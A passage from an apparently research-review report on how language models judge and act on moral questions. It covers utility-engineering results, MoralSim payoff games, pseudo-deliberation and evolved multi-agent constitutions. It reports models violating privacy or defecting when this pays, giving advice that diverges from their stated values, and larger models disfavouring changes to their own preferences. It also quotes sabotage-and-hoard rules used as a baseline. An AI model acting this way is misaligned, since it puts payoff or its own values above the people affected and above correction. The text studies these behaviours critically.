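GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of its replies, probably because "Should I" made the question look like a request for advice, so its 14% does not reflect a moral objection to pulling the lever. When Himmelreich described the case, GPT-4o always approved of pulling the lever and never of pushing. People also approve of pulling more than pushing, but they disagree with one another about both cases, and a model that gives the same answer a hundred times doesn't reproduce that disagreement.

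GPT-4o's answers also changed over time, even with the same model version and question. The share of yes answers to the original lever question fell from 30% on 5 March 2026 to 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the software it runs around the model.

### Values inferred from choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's values fit together, which verdicts on single cases don't show. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked about each selected pair 20 times, ten times in each order, to cancel out any preference for the first option.

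They then looked for a utility function, which gives each outcome a number such that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. Because models do not always choose consistently, each outcome *x* gets a bell curve of possible utilities, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the mean for *x* is 1 higher than the mean for the other option and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the means and variances to some of GPT-4o's choices and used them to predict the rest. They were right 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a program that chose at random. Larger models were generally more predictable.

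Some of the values the researchers found would trouble many people. To compare lives in different countries, they fitted a curve for each country, *U* = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, where *U* is the utility of *N* lives. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for one, one life there has the same utility as ten in the other, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly.

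These ratios conflict with the norm that all lives count equally, but they don't show how much GPT-4o differs from real people. Mazeika and colleagues did not give the same choices to people, whose answers might also reveal preferences they would disown. The paper's closest comparison used a citizens' assembly that a language model simulated from US census profiles. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time, and 90.6% after training on the assembly's preferences.

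Two other findings matter for evolution. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had flipped. This could affect how they revise their own principles, although the researchers found no sign that current models actively resist such changes. Larger models' utilities were also more similar to one another, probably because their pre-training data overlap.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubt that the values are as coherent as this suggests. They took outcomes from the same list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. One set might range from slowing an endangered species' decline to restoring it fully. After checking the order with another model, they kept 100 sets and had models compare each version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model that prefers saving a species to receiving some sum of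 money should still prefer it when the rescue is more complete. The seven comparisons with a given outcome passed only if the model chose each better version at least as often as every worse one.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of sequences passed. When the models compared two steps of one ladder directly, they chose the better version 97.3% of the time, so they could recognise the order of the steps. Their choices often didn't follow that order when they compared each step with something else.

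The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a model that got each of the six upward steps right 92% of the time, independently, would complete only about 61% of the ladders without a mistake. Models can therefore have real preferences and still contradict themselves often. The ladder test is also lenient in one respect, because a model that always rejects all seven versions passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on scored highest, at 80.1%, and its choices changed little from step to step.

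Ajayi and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size. With reasoning switched off, the full GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini 54.1%. Letting the models reason helped more than making them larger, and raised the smallest version's pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2%. Reasoning models were least consistent about personal freedom (39%) and religion (43%), and most consistent about life and species (89%). If a population's views on religion shift during evolution, some of that shift may come from inconsistency that the starting model already had.

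Post-training may account for much of the consistency models do have. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pre-trained passed 10.1% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the finished model. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers read the pre-trained version's preferences from its token probabilities instead of its answers.

### Learning a value from examples

An agent that learns from experience has to work out which value lies behind an example. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models do this. For example, a user might keep choosing AI tools that avoid harm and use formal language over tools that promote justice and use informal language. These choices do not show whether the user cares about avoiding harm or about formal language. The model then has to predict whether the user would pick an informal tool that avoids harm or a formal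 tool that promotes justice.

Nine models followed the moral value in 30% of 104,725 trials, where guessing would give 50%. Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 40 made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and telling them to look for the deeper value raised it only to 33%.

This doesn't mean that models lack the values. Both explanations fit the examples equally well, and no people did the same task, so human performance is unknown. People predicted the user's choice correctly 91% of the time, but only after the researchers told them which value the user held. The models also did well with that information.

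The result shows a tendency to favor the more visible of two explanations. This could matter when a language model writes the variants in an evolutionary experiment. For example, a successful constitution might be both fair and very short. If the model rewriting it treated brevity as the reason for its success, later versions could become shorter and less fair.

### When the moral choice costs something

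*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) introduced MoralSim, a set of games in which the moral choice earns an agent less. In one game, a prisoner's dilemma, the agent runs an AI company and decides whether to train its model on data that violates users' privacy. Suppose 100 new users are available each month. If both the agent's company and its rival respect privacy, they get 50 users each. If only one does, it gets 25 and the other gets 75. If both violate privacy, the scandal leaves them with 30 each. The agent gains more users by violating privacy whatever its rival does, but both companies do better if they both respect privacy than if they both violate it.

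The other game is a public goods game, in which players pay into a shared fund that grows and is then split equally. With two players and a fund that grows by half, an agent that pays in 10 gets back only 7.5 from its contribution, although the pair gains 5 in total.

Each game had a neutral version and three moral versions, about privacy, pollution and a contract to report earnings honestly. The researchers also varied whether the opponent always cooperated or always defected, and whether low earnings could end the game early. That made 32 set-ups, and each of nine models played every set-up five times. The table gives results for five of the models. The first two columns show how often each model cooperated or, in the public goods game, the average share it contributed. The last two show how often it earned enough to continue in rounds where it could have been eliminated.

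| Model | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral | Survival, neutral | Survival, moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 100% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 100% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 96.7% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 100% | 100% |

Every model cooperated more in the moral versions, so they did respond to ethical considerations. But they differed greatly, and none behaved morally throughout. If survival in these games decided which agents got copied, selection would favour Qwen3-235B over GPT-4o, and the population would begin to lose moral conduct it started with.

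Most models behaved best when they had signed a contract with a business partner and worst when users' privacy was at stake. They were more careful with the other player than with outsiders who would suffer from their choice. This resembles the failure that Hendrycks predicts under selection, but here it appears without selection. The players' relationship could also explain the difference, since they were partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two.

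MoralSim has no human players, and people often defect in such games too, so a score of 50% might be above or below the human average. Backmann and colleagues also didn't ask the models what an agent ought to do in the same situations, so the games show how the models behave under pressure but not how often they break rules they endorse.

### Stated values and actual advice

Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, made that comparison directly for advice, using 4,941 situations they collected in which someone asks for guidance. For each situation, a model first stated whether advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral about each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then wrote the advice, either at once or after four steps of reasoning, and another model judged which values the advice expressed.

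GPT-4o scored 0.451 when it answered immediately and 0.422 when it reasoned first, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. In a comparison of four models on 500 of the situations, random labels scored about 0.30. Reasoning lowered the scores of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, but slightly raised Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-4o often mentioned achievement and power in its reasoning and then left them out of its advice.

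Rakshit and colleagues call this "pseudo-deliberation", because the reasoning looks principled but does not bring the advice closer to the stated values. However, the low scores exaggerate the problem. The researchers count a value that the advice never mentions as neutral, so a focused reply loses marks without contradicting any stated value. On their other measure, GPT-4o's average gap per value was only about a third of the distance from "encourage" to "neutral". The results are still a reason for caution about self-evolution, because an agent might reason its way to a rule that has little effect on what it does.

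### Choosing goals

Agents that revise themselves may also decide what to pursue. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the goals that models and people choose when nobody sets one. In the study's game, a player picks one of six potions and tries to discover its recipe, which has two or four ingredients. After 144 free attempts, a surprise test covers all the recipes. The researchers ran five models 50 times each and compared them with 175 people.

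In a potion-making game, people usually explored the potions gradually and then practised the recipes they had found. They chose the same potion twice in a row 54% of the time. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B repeated potions more often and preferred easy ones. Both succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on a surprise test, because they had kept making potions they already knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved most like people. Instructing models to act like the human participants made little difference.

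The study shows that a model trained on human writing doesn't necessarily share people's curiosity. It didn't test whether models would choose good goals, because choosing potions isn't a moral matter. Runs of the same model also varied less than people did, so a population that starts as copies of one model may give selection less variety to act on than a human group would.

### Reading later results against this baseline

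Researchers need the starting model's score to tell whether evolution brought a population closer to human moral judgement. A final population might agree with people on 85% of moral cases. If the starting model agreed on 89%, evolution made the match worse. If it agreed on 60%, something during evolution improved the match. On a test like the rewritten MoReBench, where even very small models score close to 90, researchers could detect a decline much more easily than an improvement.

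Evolved models can also inherit a mismatch with human judgement from the starting model. Qwen3-235B violated users' privacy from the start, so agents that do this after many rounds of competition may not have learned it by competing. Before attributing the behaviour to selection, an experimenter would need to measure how the starting model acts in the same game. Asking it questions about privacy would be a poor substitute, because models can act very differently from what they say. The experimenter should also give the final test to some unevolved copies at the same time as the evolved ones. Otherwise a change like the 16-point fall in GPT-4o's answers over nine days could look like an effect of evolution.

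Comparing populations that began with different models is of limited help. If large models have similar values because they were trained on much the same text, their descendants could agree with one another, and with people, without selection having produced the agreement. Researchers also can't use one model's baseline for another, because conduct varies so much between models. None of these studies tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, the model in Pilgrim's arithmetic market.

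Evolution could have a larger visible effect on how a model behaves than on its moral verdicts. If selection raised Qwen3-235B's cooperation in the moral games from 7.9% to 70%, the starting model's behaviour could not explain the rise. Its training might explain it, because the training text already covered privacy and honest dealing. Selection would then have led the model to act on norms it had already learned, which is a smaller achievement than discovering them.

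## What rules emerge when a constitution is evolved for a stable society?

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, evolved a set of written rules for a simulated society and concluded that "cooperative norms can be discovered rather than prescribed". The evolved rules scored more than twice as high on the researchers' own measure as the instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest. The rules are in plain English, so anyone can compare them with human norms.

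### The society

Six agents live on a grid of 36 squares for 40 turns. All run on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and each sees only its own square and the eight around it. Three agents form the Shelter team, which needs 150 units of wood for a building. The other three form the Market team, which needs 120 units of stone and 30 gems. Each turn, an agent takes one action. It can move, gather, deposit, give something away, send a message or rest. It can also try to steal, which works 40% of the time, or attack, which eliminates the target 25% of the time.

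Every ten turns, a part of the program called the Overseer removes the agent that has deposited the least. Four of the six agents are therefore removed no matter how well they all behave. An agent can avoid removal by depositing more or by making a rival deposit less, so it can benefit from harming others.

Kumar and colleagues compared four constitutions. The "Zero-Sum" rules require agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put their own survival first. The second set, based on principles from Anthropic, requires them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anthropic's model Claude 4.5 Opus wrote the third set, and the fourth was evolved.

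### The score and the search

The researchers judged each constitution by a "stability score":

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*)

*P* is productivity, the average share of the two building projects that the teams complete. *V* is the fraction of the six agents alive at the end. *C* is conflict, the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. Kumar and colleagues justify *P* by appeal to total welfare, *V* by the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst off, and *C* by a principle against harming others. Since the Overseer leaves at most two survivors, the highest possible score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.6.

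The search for better rules ran for 30 rounds:

1. Set up three separate populations of up to ten constitutions each, starting from the Zero-Sum rules.
2. Choose a parent constitution from each population, usually one with a high score.
3. Show it to GPT-OSS-120B with its score, productivity and conflict rate, and ask for an improved version.
4. Run the new version in two simulations and average the scores.
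5. Keep it if it fills a gap in the range of constitutions found so far, or beats the one in its place.
6. Every five rounds, copy the best fifth of each population into the next one.

The Zero-Sum rules scored 0. By round 4 the search had found a policy of no aggression, which raised the score to 0.147 although the teams completed only 9% of their projects. The score reached 0.254 at round 11 and 0.517 at round 18, then peaked at 0.577 in round 23, when a rule called "Deposit First" appeared. Almost all the improvement after round 4 came from faster building.

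### Where the points came from

The final comparison used ten runs of each constitution.

| Constitution | From productivity | From survival | From conflict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Sum | 0.131 | 0 | −0.200 | 0 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.149 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 0.254 | 0.100 | −0.018 | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 0.456 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.556 |

The last three constitutions each earned 0.1 for survival because two agents survived under each. The evolved rules beat "helpful, harmless, honest" by 0.307, which is exactly the difference in productivity. Productivity also explains about nine-tenths of their lead over Claude's rules. (The entries for Claude's rules add up to 0.336, slightly more than the reported score.) The 123% improvement that Kumar and colleagues report is therefore in building, since the human principles did just as well on survival and conflict.

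The researchers also varied the weights in the formula and found the same ranking in all 27 combinations. This result was nearly guaranteed for the two constitutions that matter most, because they tied on survival and conflict, and any positive weight on productivity puts the evolved rules ahead.

A later experiment shows that "stability" may have little to do with a society's welfare. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) extended the grid game to 80 turns but still removed an agent every ten turns, so none could be left at the end. The evolved rules scored 0.458 even though every agent died, because the teams had completed about 92% of their projects.

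The simulation must have differed from its published description, under which the agents could not have completed 91% of the work. In that description, an agent gathers one unit per turn, and the Overseer's removals leave the agents at most 180 turns between them, but the two projects need 300 units. The ranking of the constitutions may still be right, but other researchers would need the code to check it.

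### The seven evolved rules

Agents apply the rules in order of priority, so an earlier rule wins when two conflict.

| Priority | Rule | What agents should do | Closest human norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deposit First | deposit any resource the team needs before moving or gathering | contributing to one's group, which people seldom rank above every other duty |
| 2 | Survival Focus | keep deposits above those of the lowest teammate | looking after oneself, which people usually permit rather than require |
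| 3 | Gather & Deposit | collect needed resources when carrying none | doing one's share of the work |
| 4 | Dynamic Targeting | go where the team's shortage is largest, without crowding an ally | dividing work sensibly, which has little moral content |
| 5 | Share Resources | give surplus resources to nearby teammates | generosity, but only within the team |
| 6 | Report Rich Cluster | announce a square only if it holds at least two needed units | sharing useful information, with no duty to be truthful |
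| 7 | Conflict Avoidance | never attack or steal unless attacked in the same turn | non-aggression, with an exception for self-defence |

Contribution, sharing and non-aggression all appear in this list, so the wording partly matches human norms. The order is much less familiar, because the rule against killing comes last and most people would put it near the top. The reason given for the rule, "Minimizing conflict protects score," is also strange, since a person who refrained from killing for that reason would have no objection to killing if the scoring changed.

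The human-written constitution forbade agents from ever harming others, while the evolved version allowed retaliation, as many human codes do. Agents under both constitutions committed no attacks or thefts. The retaliation exception may never have applied, because all agents chose their actions at the same time and could not know that another was attacking them in the same turn. A more combative constitution, "Aggressive Defender", led to full conflict and scored 0.05.

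Honesty disappeared from the evolved rules. The sixth rule covers when to send a message but doesn't require it to be true, and the stability score doesn't measure truthfulness. Niranjani and colleagues studied a trading game in which the score did penalise agents for offering goods they didn't have. The top evolved rule there forbids such offers, and its summary gives the purpose as reducing conflict. In these two games, a rule about honesty emerged only where dishonesty lowered the score.

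Communication also fell. Social actions made up 62.2% of all actions under "helpful, harmless, honest" and 0.9% under the evolved rules, though an appendix gives a lower range for the human-written rules, 42–45%. Kumar and colleagues explain that agents who follow the same specific rules can predict one another and have little need to talk. The game also discouraged talking, because an agent that sent a message could do no work that turn. People who can talk while they work don't face that choice, so we can learn little from the drop about how much communication a good society needs.

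The same figure casts doubt on the rule about sharing. The researchers counted both gifts and messages as social actions. With at most 180 turns per run, 0.9% comes to fewer than two social actions, so agents almost never gave anything away, even though the constitution recommends generosity. A constitution called "Altruistic Helper" scored 0.22, worse than the ordinary human principles, because its agents passed resources to one another instead of depositing them.

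The rules also don't settle whose interests count. Most concern the agent's own team, and only the last protects the other team. The second rule encourages each agent to stay ahead of its weakest teammate, who will be eliminated. The simulation includes no humans, so it can't show whether agents following these rules would treat people well.

### Did evolution discover the norms?

The argument that the search discovered its rules has some force. The search began with rules that recommended sabotage, and no person wrote "Deposit First" or told the agents that depositing at once would work better than discussing where the wood was.

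But the researchers built much of the moral content into the score. It subtracts points for attacks and thefts, and the model rewriting the constitution received the conflict rate each time. Given both, it is not surprising that the search began to favor rules against aggression within a few rounds. The abstract says the search had no "explicit guidance toward cooperation", but this is true only in the sense that no instruction used the word "cooperation".

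Kumar and colleagues also gave the rewriting model strong hints by asking it whether the rules were specific enough, whether their order of priority was optimal and whether agents were wasting turns. They list the winning constitution's main innovations as specific rules, a strict order of priority, less communication and movement towards the team's largest shortage. The first three correspond to the hints, though selection still had to find which specific rules worked.

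Cooperative rules can also come from the language model itself. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) had the same model evolve rules for a faction whose only goal was to lower its opponents' score. The faction began with rules for hunting and stealing, and nothing rewarded it for building. With only two simulations per constitution, productive rules reappeared, and the faction's fitness fell from 0.871 in round 5 to 0.508 in round 30. With five, the faction stayed hostile throughout. More simulations give a less noisy score, so selection could counter the rewriting model's own tendencies. The original study used two simulations per constitution, so those tendencies may have shaped its rules too.

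Another experiment by Kumar, Singh and colleagues better supports the idea that cooperation can emerge. A faction that started with rules for sabotage was scored only on its own building, survival and peace among its own members. Attacking the other faction did not directly lower its score, yet it evolved to gather resources for its own projects, because productive work raised its score more than fighting did. When the faction was instead rewarded for the difference between its own score and its opponents', the search produced a contest between them. Agents selected this way leave others alone when fighting is a waste of time, which is a much weaker commitment than a norm against harming them.

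The choice of score can also change which society looks best. In a simulation of 80 agents, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026), in *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, had a language model design campaigns to persuade the population to cooperate. Cooperation reached 0.873 when the campaigns were unrestricted and 0.770 when they were governed by a constitution that banned fear and misleading claims. When the researchers multiplied cooperation by measures of autonomy, integrity and fairness, the unrestricted society scored 0.645 and the governed society 0.741. This reversal is partly built into the score, because measured autonomy falls automatically as agents' exposure to persuasion rises, and the governed version limits exposure. The result still shows that a search for cooperation alone could select a society that many people would reject.

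The five runs that Kumar and colleagues report did not arrive at similar rules, and a case for convergence would need many runs that did. The three runs with a single population reached best scores of 0.364, 0.536 and 0.255, while the two with three populations reached 0.577 and 0.530. Kumar and colleagues studied the constitution from the highest-scoring run. In one of the weaker runs, agents spent 65% of their actions on social activity, and the search never moved beyond that pattern. According to an appendix, another run settled on hoarding.

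The constitution for the grid in *Internal vs. External* contains the same seven rules in the same order and almost the same words. Niranjani and colleagues describe a search that began with a blank constitution, but two independent searches would be very unlikely to produce such similar text. The second study probably reused or inherited the first one's rules, so it probably doesn't supply another example.

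It does add a comparison with agents that had no constitution, which the original study lacked. These agents completed about 62% of their projects and committed roughly three attacks or thefts per run, while agents with the evolved rules completed 92% and committed none. The constitution therefore improved on the starting model's behaviour in this game, though every agent already had standing instructions to put gathering and depositing ahead of communication.

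Kumar and colleagues chose the goals themselves and found effective tactics for reaching them. They did not ask anyone whether the evolved rules were morally acceptable or compare the agents' decisions with those of human players, so their experiment does not directly measure how well the result matches human norms.

### What Claude knew

Claude's score of 0.332 makes evolution look much better than asking a capable model to write the rules. According to the abstract, Claude had "explicit knowledge of the objective", but the prompt in the appendix doesn't mention the stability score, its weights or the penalty for conflict. It describes the grid, the teams, the possible actions and the Overseer, then asks for four to six rules to guide the agents. It also describes the game as having no explicit winner and projects that may or may not be completed.

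Claude also got only one attempt and saw no results, while a full evolutionary run used about 180 simulations. In the prompt, agents could carry one resource at a time, but in the technical description their capacity is unlimited. A fairer comparison would give Claude the formula and let it revise its rules after the same number of trials.

Claude wrote its rules without knowing the score, and they still told agents to cooperate with their team and to avoid attacking or stealing unless absolutely necessary. So a language model could produce the main cooperative norms before any selection. Evolution mainly added instructions about what to do with wood, stone and gems.

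### Operational rules and moral principles

Kumar and colleagues argue that rules such as "deposit immediately" work better than principles such as "be helpful" because they leave less to interpretation. In one run, an agent carrying wood reasoned that honesty required it to share information, so it announced where it had found the wood. Under the evolved rules it would have deposited the wood at once. The evolved constitution also gave more consistent results, with a standard deviation of 0.008 across runs compared with 0.05 for the human principles.

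This is good evidence that specific instructions help with a specific task, but it isn't a fair test of moral principles, which aren't meant to explain when to deposit wood. A principle against harm is most useful in situations that its writers didn't foresee, and the grid game contains few of those.

To test what happens when the situation changes, Niranjani and colleagues used a public goods game in which six players each receive ten tokens a round and the shared pool grows by half. If everyone contributes everything, each gets back 15. The evolved rules required agents to contribute all ten tokens, punish anyone who gave less and announce their intention to contribute. Agents with these rules scored 0.470, compared with 0.332 for agents without a constitution.

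The researchers then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter. When every agent contributed ten tokens, each now got back only 7.5, but agents with the evolved constitution kept contributing. They scored 0.477, compared with 0.513 for agents with no constitution and 0.536 for agents who voted on their own rules during the game. An agent that understood that contributing was supposed to help everyone would have stopped, but the evolved rule preserved only the behaviour and not the reason for it.

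AI developers face the same trade-off. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving from a simple list of principles towards explaining to its model why it should act in certain ways. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic acknowledges that clear rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and make a model harder to manipulate, but warns that following them rigidly can lead to bad outcomes. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that a constitution favouring judgement should, in principle, work better when circumstances change.

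If a general principle is vague, a model has to fill in its meaning from its training data, and people can't easily see what it has filled in. Even people struggle to interpret rules consistently, as *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model on little more than the instruction to do what was good for humanity. The model detected harmful answers better than one trained on human ratings, but more specific principles gave the researchers finer control.

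### Limits and the case for readable rules

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small grid, six agents and a single kind of task, under an artificial threat of elimination. They also note that the Zero-Sum constitution represents extreme hostility rather than ordinary self-interest. They suggest testing larger populations, comparing the evolved rules with established strategies such as tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), and checking whether the rules transfer to other environments. In a first test of that kind, Kumar, Singh and colleagues pitted the evolved constitution against a rival faction that kept adapting to it for 30 rounds. The rival never took the lead, but they ran the test only once.

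*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* emphasises in its lay summary that people can inspect, audit and revise the evolved rules. This is an advantage over evolving a model's weights. A reader can see that the constitution omits honesty, ranks non-aggression last and justifies it as a way to protect the score. An operator who disliked any of this could rewrite the rules and run the simulation again. Finding a similar change among billions of weights would be far harder.

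The operator would still have to check the rules against the record of what agents did, as the neglected rule about sharing shows.

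## Which moral dispositions survive in simulated populations of agents?

Kumar and colleagues chose a score for their society and used a search to optimise it. Zhou, Tang and colleagues instead left selection to survival in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (2026), the published version of *Why Are We Moral?*. They simulated a band of hunter-gatherers in which agents with four different moralities compete. They conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness, but their counts only partly support this conclusion.

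### Life in the simulated band

Each run starts with eight agents, two of each moral type, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers wrote the types as short character descriptions, based on the philosopher Peter Singer's idea of a circle of moral concern that expands from oneself to one's family and then to others:

- **Selfish** agents care only about themselves. They want many children but won't help to raise them, and they will lie, steal or fight to get resources.
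- **Kin-focused** agents care for their relatives and may rob or kill anyone else for the family's benefit.
- **Reciprocal** agents also help agents outside the family, provided those agents would help them in return.
- **Universal** agents help everyone, even those who have hurt them, and never rob or fight. At most they stop working with an agent that exploits them.

An agent dies when its health reaches 0 or its age reaches 20. Health can't exceed 40 points and falls by one each step. Gathering plants brings up to 9 points without risk. Killing an animal brings about 13, but a hunter loses 4 if a strike fails, and a quick kill usually takes about four hunters. Whoever lands the last blow gets all the meat and decides whether to share it. Agents can also give health points away, send messages, fight and rob. A parent needs at least 12 points to reproduce and loses 10 by doing so. The child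 starts with only 3, so it usually needs feeding.

Robbery pays badly in this world. The chance that it succeeds is

*P* = 0.6 + 0.4 × tanh(*d* ÷ 5)

with a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.9. Here *d* is the robber's strength minus the victim's, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. All agents have a strength of 6, so *d* is 0 and the chance is 60%. According to the agents' instructions, success brings half the robber's strength, or 3 points, and every attempt costs 1. The robber therefore gains 0.8 points on average, less than a tenth of what one good trip to the plants can bring. If the researchers had made theft more profitable, a different morality might have done well.

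Every type of agent also received instructions with some morality built in. Each turn, an agent fills in a long memory form. For each hunt it joined, it must record whether the agent that made the kill shared the meat fairly, whether that agent was a free rider, and how it plans to retaliate. The form includes an instruction to start planning retaliation if three steps pass without sharing. The agents therefore didn't discover for themselves that free riding deserves punishment.

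### Which types survived

Zhou and colleagues ran a baseline setting eight times and three variations four times each. In the baseline, food was plentiful, agents had two rounds of talking and sharing before they acted, and they could all see each other's moral types. Each variation changed one of these conditions. A type counted as surviving if any of its members were alive at step 80, so more than one type could survive the same run.

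| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 | 4 (3) | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 (1) | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 (0) | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 (11) | 10 (6) | 8 | 4 |

The main figures come from the paper's summary, and those in brackets come from its charts of individual runs. The charts show which agents survived, and they differ from the summary in three places. The difference matters most for reciprocal agents. The summary reports that they survived in half of all runs, more than kin-focused agents did, but the charts show them surviving in only six, fewer than kin-focused agents. For the setting with one round of talk, the main text explains why reciprocal agents did well, while an appendix explains why they failed.

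The researchers' explanations for the individual settings are plausible. When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and spent their own surplus on their children. Once a family was large enough, it no longer needed anyone else. When food was scarce, reciprocal agents hunted with partners they trusted and kept others out. Kin-focused agents did badly with only one round of talk because they wanted a firm commitment before joining a dangerous hunt and often didn't get one. In one case, a kin-focused parent dropped from 15 points to 5 by having a child, then gave the child 2 more. The parent starved, and the child died soon afterwards.

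With so few runs, luck could explain many of these differences. A type with an even chance of surviving each run would survive at least three of four runs 31% of the time. Small populations also lose families by chance, as Pilgrim's market did when agents were copied at random. Zhou and colleagues report no comparison runs in which the four labels had no effect on behaviour, so we can't tell how often a type would disappear by chance.

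Selfish agents did worst overall, but in the baseline they survived as often as reciprocal agents. Their failures may also be partly due to how the researchers defined selfishness. A purely selfish agent would have no reason to reproduce, and one that fed its children would count as kin-focused, so the researchers made selfish agents have children and abandon them. Few selfish people abandon their children, and a newborn abandoned with 3 points is in danger whatever its parent's attitude to strangers.

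### The cost of moral judgment

An agent that helps only those who deserve it has to find out who they are. This takes time, which is scarce in a life of at most 20 steps, and mistakes can drive away good partners. Zhou and colleagues call this the "cost of moral judgment". Universal agents avoid it because they help everyone, and they never do anything that others could mistake for hostility. The researchers therefore expect universal morality to do best when agents find it hard to judge one another.

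The runs with hidden types fit this explanation. Universal agents survived all four, while reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones. Selfish agents passed as cooperators at first, but others stopped hunting with them after noticing that their families never shared. But the sample is small. According to the summary, universal agents survived eight of the twelve runs in the baseline and hidden-type settings, so even if hiding the types made no difference, they would survive all four hidden-type runs 14% of the time by chance.

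*Why Are We Moral?* says that universal agents led in the setting with one round of talk, and presents this as further support. But its summary has reciprocal agents ahead, three runs to two. The published charts would support the claim, so its strength depends on whether the summary or the charts are correct.

### Conflict among selfish agents

Zhou and colleagues also describe a "self-purging effect", in which selfish agents treat each other as rivals and attack first. Their main example is from a run with scarce food. At step 2, one of the two selfish agents attacked the other, reasoning that an agent of its own type would compete with it to reproduce. The victim never fought back and kept proposing hunts to the other agents, who ignored it. A kin-focused agent killed the victim at step 10, and at step 15 the same kin-focused agent and a reciprocal agent killed the attacker.

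"Self-purging" is therefore only partly accurate, since the selfish agents weakened their own side but agents of other types killed them both. The attack is still interesting because the selfish character description didn't include an instruction to fight one's own type. GPT-5-mini might have correctly inferred that attacking was good strategy, or it might have been playing a selfish character the way stories usually portray one.

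The case studies need checking against the original logs. One describes founders dying of old age at around step 33, although no agent can live longer than 20 steps. Another describes a family at step 150, although runs in that setting end at step 80.

### What the simulation can and can't find

Only the baseline was repeated with other models, so the results for scarcity, limited talk and hidden types come from GPT-5-mini alone. In the baseline, kin-focused agents were the dominant type in six of eight runs with GPT-5-mini, seven of eight with Qwen-3.5 and five of eight with Kimi-K2.5. They also led in two of four runs that began with 16 agents. The finding that agents who put their families first do well when food is plentiful therefore has the best support across models.

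A more basic limit is that the simulation can rank four moralities written by people, in one invented environment, but can't produce a new one. The agents were told to follow their assigned morality, and before acting, each had to check that its answer was faithful to its type. Children inherited their parent's type without mutation, so if a hunter had thought of drawing lots for the meat, its children would not have inherited that rule as part of their morality.

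Because the simulation has no mutation, it also can't show that a surviving morality is evolutionarily stable. A population of only universal agents would never face a selfish newcomer, although game theory suggests that unconditional helpers are easy to exploit. Two earlier studies did allow dispositions to change.

### Evolving a personality

*An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2024) used a sentence of about ten words as each agent's gene, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals." Thirty agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators earn 4 points each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

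1. A Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights read each personality and chose a move for all 16 possible histories of the last two rounds.
2. Every agent played 20 rounds against every other, with a 5% chance that any move would come out as its opposite.
3. Agents with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring.
4. In 5% of births, the model reworded the parent's sentence to sound more cooperative or more selfish, with the direction chosen at random.

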